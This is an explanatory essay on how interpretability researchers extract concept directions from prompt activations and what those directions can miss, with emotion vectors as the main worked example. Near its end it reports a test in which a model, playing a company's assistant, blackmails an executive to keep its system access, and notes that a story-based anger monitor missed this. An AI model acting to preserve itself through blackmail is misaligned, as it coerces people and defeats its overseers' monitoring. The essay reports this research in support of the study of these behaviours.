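# Whether activations collected from prompts capture all of a concept's representations in a language model

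## How activations are collected and what can be missed

Interpretability research studies how neural networks work internally. Much of it examines how the numbers inside a network represent concepts such as anger, truth or grammatical gender. To find a language model's representation of a concept, researchers usually write or generate some texts with the concept and some without it, run the model on both, and record its activations, which are the numbers it computes. They then reduce the recordings to something small, often a single vector, and treat the result as the model's representation of the concept.

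Researchers collect activations from a finite set of texts of particular kinds, but the model can process any text. A vector found from short stories may describe how the model represents anger in short stories and leave out what it computes about anger in a legal complaint or a long quarrel between two users. Researchers often can't tell from the vector alone whether this has happened for a given concept, or how they would detect it.

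### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the smaller models that researchers can run themselves, the list is a few thousand numbers long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, so the vector gathers information from layer to layer. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Layers also move information between positions through attention, in which the computation at one token uses additional vectors, called keys and values, from earlier tokens. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position, and in most of this work it comes from the residual stream.

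Qwen3-8B, a small open model common in this research, has 36 layers, so a story of 200 tokens gives 7,200 activations, one for each token at each layer. Activations at the same token can represent different things depending on the layer. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compared activations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for messages in which a user reports feeling an emotion and messages in which the user reports not feeling it. At the emotion word, early layers carry a similar signal for the emotion in both versions, but by the late layers the signal in the negated version has dropped to nearly zero. An activation recorded at that word is therefore close to the meaning of the word in early layers and closer to the meaning of the sentence in late ones.

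### The standard procedure

Collecting activations starts with prompts. The simplest design is the contrast pair, two texts meant to differ only in whether the concept is present. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) includes some very short pairs, such as "I feel great today." and "I feel bad today." for sentiment, or "Nothing interests me." and "Everything interests me." for depression. Other groups have a language model write whole stories. Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics.

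The researcher then runs the model on each text and keeps activations from a chosen layer and position. These choices vary a good deal. Sofroniew and colleagues average over all tokens of a story from the 50th onward, because the emotion should be apparent by then, and mostly report results from a layer about two-thirds of the way up. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much simpler method, which is to prompt the model with "Tell me about" followed by a word and keep only the activation at the last token before the reply. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) takes activations from the tokens of the word itself, because it deals with early layers, where information about a concept is mainly at the tokens that name it.

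What remains is to summarise. The most common summary is the *difference of means*. Write $P$ for the set of prompts with the concept, $N$ for the set without it, and $\mathbf{h}_\ell(x)$ for the activation kept from prompt $x$ at layer $\ell$. Then

$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\mathbf{h}_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\mathbf{h}_\ell(x).$$

When the prompts are stories, $\mathbf{h}_\ell(x)$ is an average over the story's tokens, so activations are averaged twice, over tokens and then over texts, before the subtraction. The result is a *direction*, a single vector along which the concept supposedly varies. When one direction is not enough, researchers fit a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of several directions.

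The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common on average. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) have a model write both stories of a pair from one shared setup, so that setting, genre and language cancel. The resulting vector represents a contrast rather than the concept alone, so they treat the concept and its opposite together as the unit. For example, honesty against deception and honesty against tact may well give different vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues instead subtract the average over the different emotions they study. This removes topic and prose style, but also anything that all the emotions share. If the model has a general signal for "this character is feeling something strongly", that signal will be largely absent from the vector for anger.

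Researchers use the finished direction to measure how strongly the concept is present in new activations (probing) and to change the model's output by adding the vector to its activations as it runs (steering). In a narrower sense, a *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read the concept from activations.

### The same difficulty in image models

Both the procedure and the worry about its examples predate today's language models. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector for image classifiers. An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The examples define the concept, and some of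 the paper's experiments used as few as 30 images from a search engine.

A random collection of images also produces a vector, but a meaningless one. "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" therefore repeats the training many times, typically 500, against different random counterexamples, and keeps only concepts whose scores are consistent. This is a good way to detect meaningless vectors, but it doesn't test whether the positive examples cover the concept, since those stay the same in every run. For example, a set of striped objects could pass even if they were all on the left of the picture.

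*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) shows that the label on a set of examples does not determine what the resulting concept vector represents. Experiments on synthetic images with controlled object positions showed that a vector can represent stripes in one part of an image rather than stripes in general. The paper also reports that a vector for one concept can carry information about another, that vectors from different layers affect the network differently, and that, in a skin-cancer application, the choice of negative examples can substantially change what a vector means.

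*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, gives the standard statement of the problem for language models. It lists two main difficulties with probes. They need carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts, and they detect correlations rather than causes. The review concludes from the need for data that probing can only identify concepts researchers were already looking for. The same reasoning seems to apply within a single concept. Prompts about anger reveal the forms of anger that somebody thought to write down, plus any others that share a direction with them.

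A probe can detect information about a concept even if the model never uses that information. Under a broad definition, a representation is anything in the activations that carries information about the concept, so the probe has found one. A narrower definition also requires the model to use the information, so the probe's result is only a hypothesis until it is tested with an intervention such as steering. The broad definition is better suited to asking what a set of prompts has missed, because information that has no effect in the recorded contexts may have one in others.

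### What "all of a concept's representations" could mean

*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for methods that locate concepts with many possible values, such as animals or countries. It defines a representation as *complete* if all the information relevant to the concept can be extracted from it, and *exclusive* if unrelated information cannot. If a subspace is complete, the directions at right angles to it should hold nothing more about the concept. Completeness is an ideal, and the definition doesn't specify what "all the information" covers. The phrase has at least four interpretations, and a result can satisfy one of them while failing the others.

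"All of a concept's representations" could mean its representations in all contexts. No finite set of prompts can cover every context. Appapogu and colleagues make a similar point about their own data: nobody is going to collect every animal, so a good method has to recover a structure that also fits animals it never saw. The realistic quantity to measure is *coverage*, the share of contexts, under a stated distribution of prompts, in which the reported representation accounts for the concept. Coverage can be worse than it looks. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 model from yes/no questions with nothing else in the context. The direction cleanly separated true from false answers to new questions. But after a few exchanges in which the user declared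 an opposite day, the false answers lay further toward the "factual" end than the true ones. The researchers then included opposite-day prompts and fitted a more robust direction. It also reversed when they replayed a long conversation about the model's consciousness and asked questions on that topic, though generic science questions were largely unaffected.

Capturing all of a concept's representations could mean finding all the directions that represent it. For a two-sided concept such as refusing or complying with a request, a single direction is often enough for steering. But a direction that separates texts about animals from other texts may not include what distinguishes a heron from a pike, which a complete representation of animals would have to include.

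Capturing all of a concept's representations could mean collecting activations at every layer and token position. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) fits probes at every layer because, when a prompt tells a model to avoid a concept, the concept might grow stronger in the middle layers and fade before the end. A researcher who probed only the final layer could then wrongly conclude that the model had never represented the concept.

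The collected activations could also represent a concept in a form that a linear method cannot read. For example, the days of the week tend to lie on a circle in activation space. No single direction puts seven points on a circle in their proper order, and the difference of means between texts with and without a weekday is one vector, which does not describe the circle. A two-dimensional plane can contain the circle, but a method that finds only the plane misses the order of the days, which depends on their positions along the circle.

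### Three ways of missing something

The procedure can miss a representation because the relevant context was *never sampled*, because the context was sampled but the information was *lost in the summary*, or because the information lies *outside the recording*. New kinds of prompts help with contexts that were never sampled. If the information was lost in the summary, the existing recordings are sufficient, but researchers have to analyse them differently, perhaps with a nonlinear method. If the information lies outside the recording, researchers have to record other layers, positions or parts of the model.

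Conversations supply an example of a context never sampled. After finding their emotion vectors from third-person stories, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and varied the two parties' emotions independently. The model turned out to have one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking at the moment and another set for the emotion of the other party. The two sets are nearly orthogonal, that is, at right angles, so a reading along one gives almost no information about the other. The vectors from the stories resemble the present-speaker set. Anyone who had stopped at the stories would have had 171 well-behaved vectors and no hint of the rest. (One can argue about whether the second set represents quite the same concept. It also seems to contain something of how the present speaker might react to the other's feelings.)

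Now suppose that the prompts had included both situations, but in unequal amounts. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the present-speaker direction for anger and $\mathbf{w}$ the other-speaker direction, equally long and exactly at right angles, and let nine tenths of the angry passages be of the present-speaker kind. If everything else cancels, the difference of means is

$$\mathbf{v} = 0.9\,\mathbf{u} + 0.1\,\mathbf{w}.$$

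The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is about 0.99 between $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{u}$, and about 0.11 between $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$. The recordings contain both forms, but the summary contains, for practical purposes, only one. Collecting ten times as many prompts in the same proportions would make the estimate of $\mathbf{v}$ more precise but would not fix this problem.

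Activations saved from only some layers can miss information that appears in others. Sofroniew and colleagues tested a prompt in which a user says they feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening. At the digit that differs, early layers show no clear systematic difference along the emotion vectors, but in later layers the signal for "terrified" is markedly higher for the larger dose. A researcher who had saved only early-layer activations at that digit could not recover this difference by adding prompts or refining the averaging.

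In real cases it can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state that would mark a character as angry at every token, even where the anger has no bearing on the text. They built dialogues in which characters express an emotion, hide it or talk about something else, and trained one classifier on all of them to tell 15 emotions apart. Its accuracy on held-out examples was between 39 and 83 per cent, depending on the condition, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it over a large collection of natural documents, the passages with the strongest readings had little emotional content, and they suspected that the classifier had picked up quirks of the training dialogues. They concluded that if a lasting state exists, the model probably represents it nonlinearly or holds it implicitly in the keys and values.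 A nonlinear representation might still be in the activations they recorded, and a better way of summarising those activations might reveal it. A recording of the residual stream leaves out the keys and values, which are separate vectors.

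## Choosing prompts that vary in the ways that matter

Varying the prompts is the obvious way to cover unsampled contexts, but it can also contaminate the vector, because anything that varies together with the concept ends up in it.

Both effects are visible in the difference of means. Sort the prompts into *families* that share a form, such as stories, dialogues or arithmetic statements. Let $\mathbf{b}_k$ be the average activation on texts of family $k$ without the concept, and $\mathbf{c}_k$ what the concept adds in that family. If family $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the texts with the concept and $q_k$ of the texts without it, then

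$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_k p_k\,\mathbf{c}_k \;+\; \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\mathbf{b}_k.$$

If most of the angry texts are dialogues and most of the calm ones are stories, the second sum adds a difference between dialogues and stories that has nothing to do with the concept. Researchers match their texts because this sum disappears when each family is equally common on both sides. Matching doesn't stop the first sum from blending the concept's forms in different families, as in the earlier example of the two speakers. The researcher will only notice the blending after computing $\mathbf{c}_k$ for each family and comparing the results.

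Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that an explanation of an image classifier can change a great deal depending on the labelled dataset used to find the concepts. They suggested that such explanations may not hold outside that dataset.

For language models, the main choices are these:

| What can vary | What a narrow or unbalanced choice risks |
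|---|---|
| Topic | The vector partly separates topics, for example if most of the angry texts are about neighbours |
| Genre and format | The vector describes the concept in stories and leaves out dialogue, code or legal prose |
| Language | The vector depends on English words |
| Length | Short texts miss effects that build up over a long conversation |
| Who holds the concept | The vector covers whoever is speaking and leaves out the other party |
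| Named or implied | The vector detects the word for the concept |
| Expressed or hidden | Readings stay low when a character conceals an emotion |
| Who wrote the text | The vector contains the stock phrases of the language model that wrote the examples |
| Negative examples | The vector separates the concept from its opposite, and the researcher takes it for a detector of the concept |

Even with only two values each, the nine choices give 512 kinds of prompt, so nobody tries them all. Researchers have to guess which differences change the model's representation and then check the guess.

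### Concept absent or concept reversed

The negative examples deserve attention first because mistakes in them are hard to see afterwards. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) tracks the directions of 17 concepts, including deception, negation and urgency, through the layers of 29 open models. Each concept had 250 contrast pairs (one had 249), generated by 14 language models. Henry intended each negative to be a similar sentence without the concept, and kept a pair only if several models agreed on its label.

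Thirty-one people then rated 180 of the pairs. For 14 of the 17 concepts, the negatives passed at least 76 per cent of the time. The figure was about 63 per cent for causation and deception. For moral valence it was 45 per cent, and none of the ten rated pairs got clean agreement from two raters. The problem in all three cases was that the negatives expressed the opposite of the concept. The negatives for moral valence, for instance, were morally bad when they should have been neutral.

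A vector computed from pairs of deceptive and honest prompts can be used to distinguish a lie from a confession, but it may be of little use for distinguishing either from unrelated text, such as a recipe.

Automated checks don't catch this, because a classifier separates opposites at least as easily as it separates presence from absence. Checking that the directions are stable doesn't catch it either. When Henry split each concept's pairs in half and computed a direction from each half, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.97 across seven of the models. Only the human raters found the problem. Their ratings cost little compared with running 29 models, and a few dozen per concept would have been enough to find the worst case.

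The positive and negative labels had also been swapped in about 72 per cent of the corpus's pairs for exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system without permission. If a share $r$ of otherwise similar pairs has swapped labels, the difference of means changes from $\mathbf{v}$ to $(1-2r)\,\mathbf{v}$. For $r = 0.72$ this is $-0.44\,\mathbf{v}$, a shorter vector pointing the opposite way. Henry compares directions by the absolute value of the cosine, which ignores sign, so the error would hardly have affected the comparison. Steering a model with the vector, however, would have pushed it the wrong way. Henry corrected the labels and extracted the concept again.

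The opposite-pole negatives undermine claims about what the directions for the three affected concepts mean, but they don't change Henry's result about which layer to take a direction from. Henry found that a direction taken after it had stopped rotating beat one taken at the layer of greatest separation in 69.2 per cent of cases, and the figure is the same without those three concepts. A further control suggested that the advantage came simply from using later layers.

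Negatives that express a neighbouring concept cause a subtler problem. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) discusses a case from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue et al., 2026), which extracted a direction for pain from 25 open models. The main set had 100 sentences about kinds of pain and 100 controls, which included fear and negative emotion as well as neutral statements. The resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for fear, which looked like evidence that the models represent pain separately from general distress. A second version measured the directions against neutral text instead. The cosine with fear rose to 0.58, and the cosine with negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77.

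A small example shows why. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be a distress signal that pain and fear share, and let $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{f}$ be what is specific to each. Take the three to be equally long and at right angles, with neutral text at zero. Measured against neutral text, pain is $\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{p}$ and fear is $\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{f}$, and their cosine is 0.5. Now let the controls for pain be half fear and half neutral. The pain vector becomes

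$$(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{p}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{f}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{f},$$

and its cosine with $\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{f}$ is exactly 0. The model hasn't changed at all. The low overlap comes from the subtraction.

So it makes sense to record activations on at least three sets of texts: one with the concept, one with its opposite or a close neighbour, and one with neither. The researcher can then use the same activations to compute a vector for each contrast, and report which contrast a claim is based on.

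### Text written by language models

Most of the prompts in this research come from language models because writing 200,000 stories by hand would be impractical. The vector may therefore partly represent how language models write about a concept, as Henry acknowledges. In a companion study, leaving out any one of the 14 generators did not change the results. That can rule out the quirks of a single generator, but not habits that all 14 share. Henry describes a direct test but has not run it. It would repeat the work on pairs written by people, alongside a control set in the same register.

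Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 for diverse stories that did not repeat turns of phrase, but such habits are easy to find in the five samples they published for each of twelve emotions. A character wipes sweaty palms on their jeans in two of the five "nervous" stories, one "guilty" story and one "desperate" story. If this pattern holds across the 1,200 "nervous" stories, part of the vector for nervousness may represent sweaty palms and jeans.

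However, Sofroniew and colleagues argue about a different dataset that if the model under study also wrote the texts, its biases about an emotion may be part of what the researchers want to know. That seems fair for a claim about how Claude portrays nervousness, but it is less helpful for detecting nervousness in messages from real users.

### A design with 171 emotions

The emotion study is a useful example because its prompts are public and the researchers kept adding new kinds. It has 12 stories for each combination of emotion and topic, or 205,200 in all. The 100 topics are small events in private or working life, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a student accused of plagiarism. Every emotion is paired with every topic equally often, so topic contributes almost nothing to the second sum in the formula above. The researchers also requested a mix of first-person and third-person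 narration in the prompt.

The texts varied in topic but were similar in other ways. Each is about a paragraph long and tells a story in which someone feels the emotion in question, and the published samples are all in English. Varying the topic couldn't reveal a form of anger that appears only in long arguments or business letters. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the intended emotion was present, which could catch stories that failed to convey it but couldn't show that a genre was missing.

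Averaging activations from the 50th token onward also affects the result, because it gives every token after the opening equal weight, including those unrelated to the emotion. When the researchers looked at individual tokens, the readings were highest on the parts of a story that express the emotion or let the reader infer it. This suggests that the averaging worked, but it is little evidence about emotional content that the average diluted.

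Some unwanted differences remained after the subtraction, so the researchers added a second step. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant with no emotion at all, on subjects such as programming, history and practical questions. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and kept enough of these directions to account for 50 per cent of the variance. With the directions written as unit vectors $\mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_m$, the cleaned vector is

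$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i)\,\mathbf{e}_i.$$

The reasoning is that whatever varies strongly in text without emotion can't be emotion. The step works for things that vary in the neutral text, but it can't be relied on to remove a habit that appears only in emotional stories, such as mentioning sweaty palms, which wouldn't come up in a conversation about sorting algorithms. It could also remove part of an emotion's representation if the model uses the same direction for that emotion and for an ordinary property such as urgency. In this case the step made little difference. It reduced fluctuations from token to token, and the main findings also held with the raw vectors.

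The researchers then ran the model on large collections of documents unrelated to the stories, including web text and real conversations with chatbots. The passages with the highest readings for each emotion did illustrate that emotion. This check is valuable because none of the text was written for the experiment, so a vector made of accidental patterns would probably fail it. But checking only the highest readings can only expose false positives. It would miss an angry passage with a low reading, which is the kind of passage that would reveal a missing representation.

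They also tested whether the vectors encode the plots of the stories along with the emotions. They added vectors to the model's activations and asked the model what had just happened. It did not invent events from the stories and usually answered that it had no context.

### Naming an emotion and implying it

The instruction for the stories forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and required the writer to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. This precaution is sensible, but a weaker model may not follow the instruction. In a replication by Ogunlana (2026), which Barenholtz used, a small Qwen model generated 1,300 texts under the same prompt and a matching one for neutral dialogues. Of these, 493 were discarded, nearly all because they named an emotion.

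To test the finished vectors on implied emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote one user message for each of twelve emotions. In the message for sadness, the user says their dog has died after fourteen years. In the one for fear, the user says someone is breaking into the flat and their phone is nearly dead. The researchers compared the activation at the last token before the assistant's reply with the twelve vectors, and the intended emotion generally stood out.

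Readings for the "loving" vector were also raised in all twelve cases, including the break-in, which the researchers connect with the assistant's tendency to answer with empathy. In another eight messages, they made the user's emotion differ from that of the expected reply, as when a user complains about a useless answer. Readings at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings just before the reply. The later readings predicted the emotion of the reply much better (correlation 0.87, against 0.59 for the earlier ones). The same prompt can therefore give the user's emotion or the assistant's, depending on the token, so anyone who varies who holds the concept also has to vary the recording position.

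Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the design at full scale on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that is probably far smaller than Sonnet 4.5. The intended emotion ranked first for nine of the twelve implied messages, and its average rank was 1.33. An earlier attempt with 30 emotions, 10 topics and 5 stories had got six of twelve, with an average rank of 3.17. The numbers of emotions, topics and stories all increased at once, so we can't tell which made the difference. Hong's list of emotions also differs from Anthropic's. Hong's results include "soothed", "repulsed" and "revolted", which are not among Anthropic's 171 words, and because each vector is relative to the average over the list, a different list shifts every vector a little.

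The replication's steering results differed from the original's. In Sonnet 4.5, emotions whose readings correlated with the model's preference for an activity also tended to raise that preference when the researchers added the emotions' vectors (correlation 0.85). In Llama, the correlation was stronger but negative ($-0.96$), which Hong attributes to a strong suppression of unsafe activities. The effects in Llama were tiny, though. Adding the "content" vector shifted its preferences by about 5 points, whereas "blissful" shifted Sonnet's by 212. Hong also steered at one layer, while the original used several. The readings seem to carry over between models much better than the effects on behaviour.

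Implied emotions can be identified well above chance without a language model. Barenholtz ran the same procedure with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on which other words it tends to appear near. He represented each of the 709 usable stories from the Qwen replication by the plain average of its word vectors, which ignores word order, and computed a direction for each of the twelve emotions. On topics he had held back, these directions ranked the right emotion first for 41 to 51 per cent of stories, compared with 8.3 per cent for guessing. When he tested one emotion at a time, a story with the emotion scored higher than a story without it 84 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

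Even directions made from the emotion words alone, without stories, scored 75 to 80 per cent on that second measure. A story that can't use the word "grief" can still include funerals, empty chairs and black coats. The result isn't limited to stories written under such a ban. On human-written comments covering 27 emotions, Barenholtz's averages scored 79 to 82 per cent, and they lost only about a point when he removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym.

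This shows that a vector based only on vocabulary can pass the test of implied emotions on new topics. It does not show that Sonnet 4.5 represents only vocabulary. Barenholtz says so himself, and he did not have the original stories. Sofroniew and colleagues had thought that a simple embedding of the stories might also reproduce the way the emotions group together.

A better guard is to keep the wording fixed and change its meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with templates in which only a number varies, as in the Tylenol example. An average of word vectors barely differs between such prompts, and Barenholtz names these templates among the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself. Hong found the expected trend, such as more fear at higher doses, in 19 of 24 combinations of template and emotion. The trend was strong in 20 of the 24, so at least one ran strongly in the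 wrong direction. A vector extracted only from these narrow templates would be about doses and hours without food, so they work best for testing a vector extracted from richer texts.

### What dialogues and hidden emotions added

After working with stories, natural documents and implied emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had a vector for each emotion that had passed every check. Prompts in new formats then revealed representations that none of those checks had indicated.

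The first new format was the dialogues described earlier, in which the researchers drew the human's and the assistant's emotions separately at random. They computed four vectors per emotion: the human's emotion during the human's turns, the human's emotion during the assistant's turns, and the same two for the assistant. Comparing these vectors compares $\mathbf{c}_k$ between families, as the formula requires. In these vectors, the model did not treat the assistant specially. The present speaker's emotion was separated from the other speaker's in the same way whichever party was speaking. Replacing the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern, and so did presenting the dialogue as a story told by the assistant.

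The present-speaker vectors resemble the story vectors more closely for some emotions than for others. When the researchers applied both sets to texts with implied emotions, one set accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in the other on average, but much less for "calm" and "loving". They suggest that people express these two emotions differently in dialogues and in stories. Story vectors for "calm" and "loving" are therefore a doubtful guide to conversations, despite the higher average across all 171 emotions.

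The reactions that seem to be mixed into the other-speaker vectors can be specific. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" are those for sorry, guilty and docile. When the researchers added the vector for "the other speaker is afraid" while the model answered a plain greeting, it told the user that they were safe. The mixing might reflect how the model plans a reaction, but the researchers point out that it might also be partly an artefact. The model that wrote the dialogues may have followed its instructions more faithfully when the two randomly chosen emotions made a plausible pair.

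The second new format separated what a character feels from what they display. The researchers took 15 emotions and generated 100 dialogues for each of the 210 ordered pairs of a real and a displayed emotion. In one dialogue, a man who has lost a promotion he desperately needed discusses it calmly with a colleague. The researchers hoped a vector for the real emotion would represent an inner state. It instead represented *deflection*, in which the situation implies an emotion the character doesn't express. On natural documents, the deflection vector for anger had its highest readings where people said they were not angry, or that it was okay, when they had reason to be angry. Adding such a vector made a grieving character claim to be fine.

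The deflection vectors have very low cosines with the story vectors for the same emotions. Some of the remaining overlap is with the emotions people display instead, such as docility in place of anger. After the researchers removed the part of each deflection vector that lay within the main directions of the story vectors, about 80 per cent of its length remained. So the deflection vectors largely capture a separate part of how the model represents anger that the story vectors did not capture.

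The difference shows up in a test in which the model, playing a company's assistant, blackmails an executive to avoid losing access to its systems. While the model drafts the threatening email in careful professional language, readings are low along the story vector for anger and high along the deflection vector. Someone monitoring the model for anger with the story vector would have seen nothing unusual. The high deflection readings don't show that the model was secretly angry, however. Steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on the rate of blackmail, which fits the idea that they represent a manner of speaking. They also have high readings on some strongly positive prompts, which the researchers could not explain, and the vectors for positive emotions are harder to interpret.

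The mixed classifier described earlier, whose strongest readings in natural documents fell on text with little emotion, was a third attempt. Its accuracy by scenario gives a hint of what may have gone wrong:

| Scenario | Accuracy (chance 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Character expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Character hides the emotion | 76% |
| Character writes a story about a different emotion | 76% |
| Character discusses somebody else's emotion | 83% |
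| Character talks about a neutral topic | 39% |

Oddly, an emotion is easier to read when a character hides it than when the character shows it. In the first four scenarios, a language model wrote both the background and the conversation, and it had access to the character's real emotion. In the last, the researchers had the model write only the background for existing neutral dialogues, and accuracy fell to about half. Information about the emotion may have leaked into the model's wording in the first four scenarios, and the classifier may have learned those leaks. Alternatively, the model may keep less of a character's emotion active when the conversation is about something else. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but only the first would also explain the empty results on natural documents.

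### What the researchers say they may have missed

Even after removing confounds, Sofroniew and colleagues describe their vectors as "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds". They found no representations specific to the assistant and none of emotional states that persist over time, but they say they can't rule out either, and their methods may have missed the persistent states. They also suspect that their prompts influenced their broader conclusion that the model represents all characters' emotions in the same way, with no special status for the first person. The vectors come from stories written to order, and the model's own replies as an assistant might have produced a different result.

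To compare Sonnet 4.5 with the version of the model before it became an assistant, they used one set of vectors for both. They looked for changes in how strongly each emotion is present and assumed that the directions keep their meaning, so the comparison would also miss any new direction that the later training created.

### When variety helps

The dialogues and the mixed classifier both added variety, but only the dialogues gave a clear answer. Each party's emotion in the dialogues was assigned at random, so neither predicted the other, apart from any slips by the writer. The researchers compared the resulting vectors before combining any of them, and the random assignment made differences between the vectors fairly easy to interpret. The mixed classifier pooled five scenarios under one set of labels and gave a single result. If the scenarios share no common signal, a flexible classifier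 can still do well by learning separate cues for each, and adding scenarios would give it more cues to learn.

The held-out test could not expose this because it used a random tenth of the examples from the same five scenarios, with the same writer and instructions. Holding out a whole scenario would have been a harder test, and researchers have done this for truth and refusal directions. Natural text was a harder test still, and it exposed the problem. A simple design can pass that test. The stories were all in one genre, with topics fully balanced, and the vectors from them identified the right emotions in many kinds of documents.

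This suggests starting with one family of prompts, balanced on everything that is easy to balance, and having people read a sample of the negatives. The next step is to add families one at a time, each with its own texts with and without the concept, and compute a vector for each. If the new vector nearly matches the old one, as happened when "Human" and "Assistant" became "Person 1" and "Person 2", that kind of variation probably doesn't need more prompts. If it points in a different direction, the cause may be the concept or the way the texts were produced. Good first checks are to change the writer and to look at the highest readings in natural text. Pooling the families before comparing their vectors loses the information that the extra prompts were meant to provide.

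## How many prompts are enough

A balanced set of prompts can still be far too small. Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{100} = (5\times 10^{4})^{100} \approx 10^{470}.$$

Most of these prompts are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to run. If only one in $10^{400}$ made sense, $10^{70}$ would remain, and a computer that had run a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than $10^{27}$. Researchers therefore have to sample, and they need to know how much a sample of a given size can miss.

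The calculations below assume that the prompts are independent draws from the distribution the researcher cares about, such as all the angry messages a product's users send.

### The chance of missing a context

Suppose one context makes up a share $p$ of the cases in which the concept occurs. For anger, it could be formal letters of complaint. A single random prompt misses it with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent prompts all miss it with probability

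$$(1-p)^n.$$

For a 95 per cent chance of meeting the context at least once, this has to be 0.05 or less, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

A context that makes up 1 per cent of cases takes 299 prompts, and one that makes up 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

These numbers are minimums. One letter of complaint among 299 angry texts has almost no influence on a difference of means. To compute a separate vector for letters, a researcher would want several of them, and would need about 1,570 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least ten. The formula also covers only one context. If there are twenty contexts at 1 per cent each, 299 prompts will miss one of them on average, and a researcher would need 594 for a 95 per cent chance of including all twenty.

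### After a run without failures

The same formula also works in reverse. Suppose a researcher tests a finished direction on $n$ new prompts and it accounts for the concept in every one. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$. Ruling out every rate that makes this chance less than 5 per cent leaves the upper bound

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

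because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. So 300 prompts without a failure support a coverage of at least 99 per cent, and 3,000 support 99.9 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such evidence, also advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. The same concern applies to activations. If the test detects only a share $s$ of the failures, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/(sn)$, so missing half of them doubles the bound.

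The bound on a subgroup's failure rate depends on the subgroup's size, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age groups and sexes. If 3,000 prompts produce no failures but only 60 of them are legal letters, the failure rate on legal letters could still be as high as 5 per cent.

The rule can show that many apparent absences are poorly supported. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* looked for RNA fragments that occur in liver tumours but not in normal tissue. Of the 981 candidates that seemed absent from matched normal tissue, only 8 had an absence that was well supported under the $3/n$ calculation. Most candidates were so rare that a small set of normal samples would probably not have contained them even if they do occur in normal tissue.

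### Templates reduce the count

The $n$ in these formulas is the number of independent draws, which can be much smaller than the number of prompts. Suppose a researcher writes 10 templates, such as "I am furious that my neighbour …", and completes each in 300 ways. That makes 3,000 prompts. But if the model's representation depends on the template and not on the ending, all 300 prompts from one template give the same result. Then $n$ is 10, and the bound after a clean run is

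$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$$

instead of 0.1 per cent. (For such a small $n$ the shortcut $3/n$ is a little off, at 30 per cent.)

The truth is usually somewhere in between. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered samples. With $m$ prompts per template and a correlation $\rho$ between results from the same template, the effective number of prompts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

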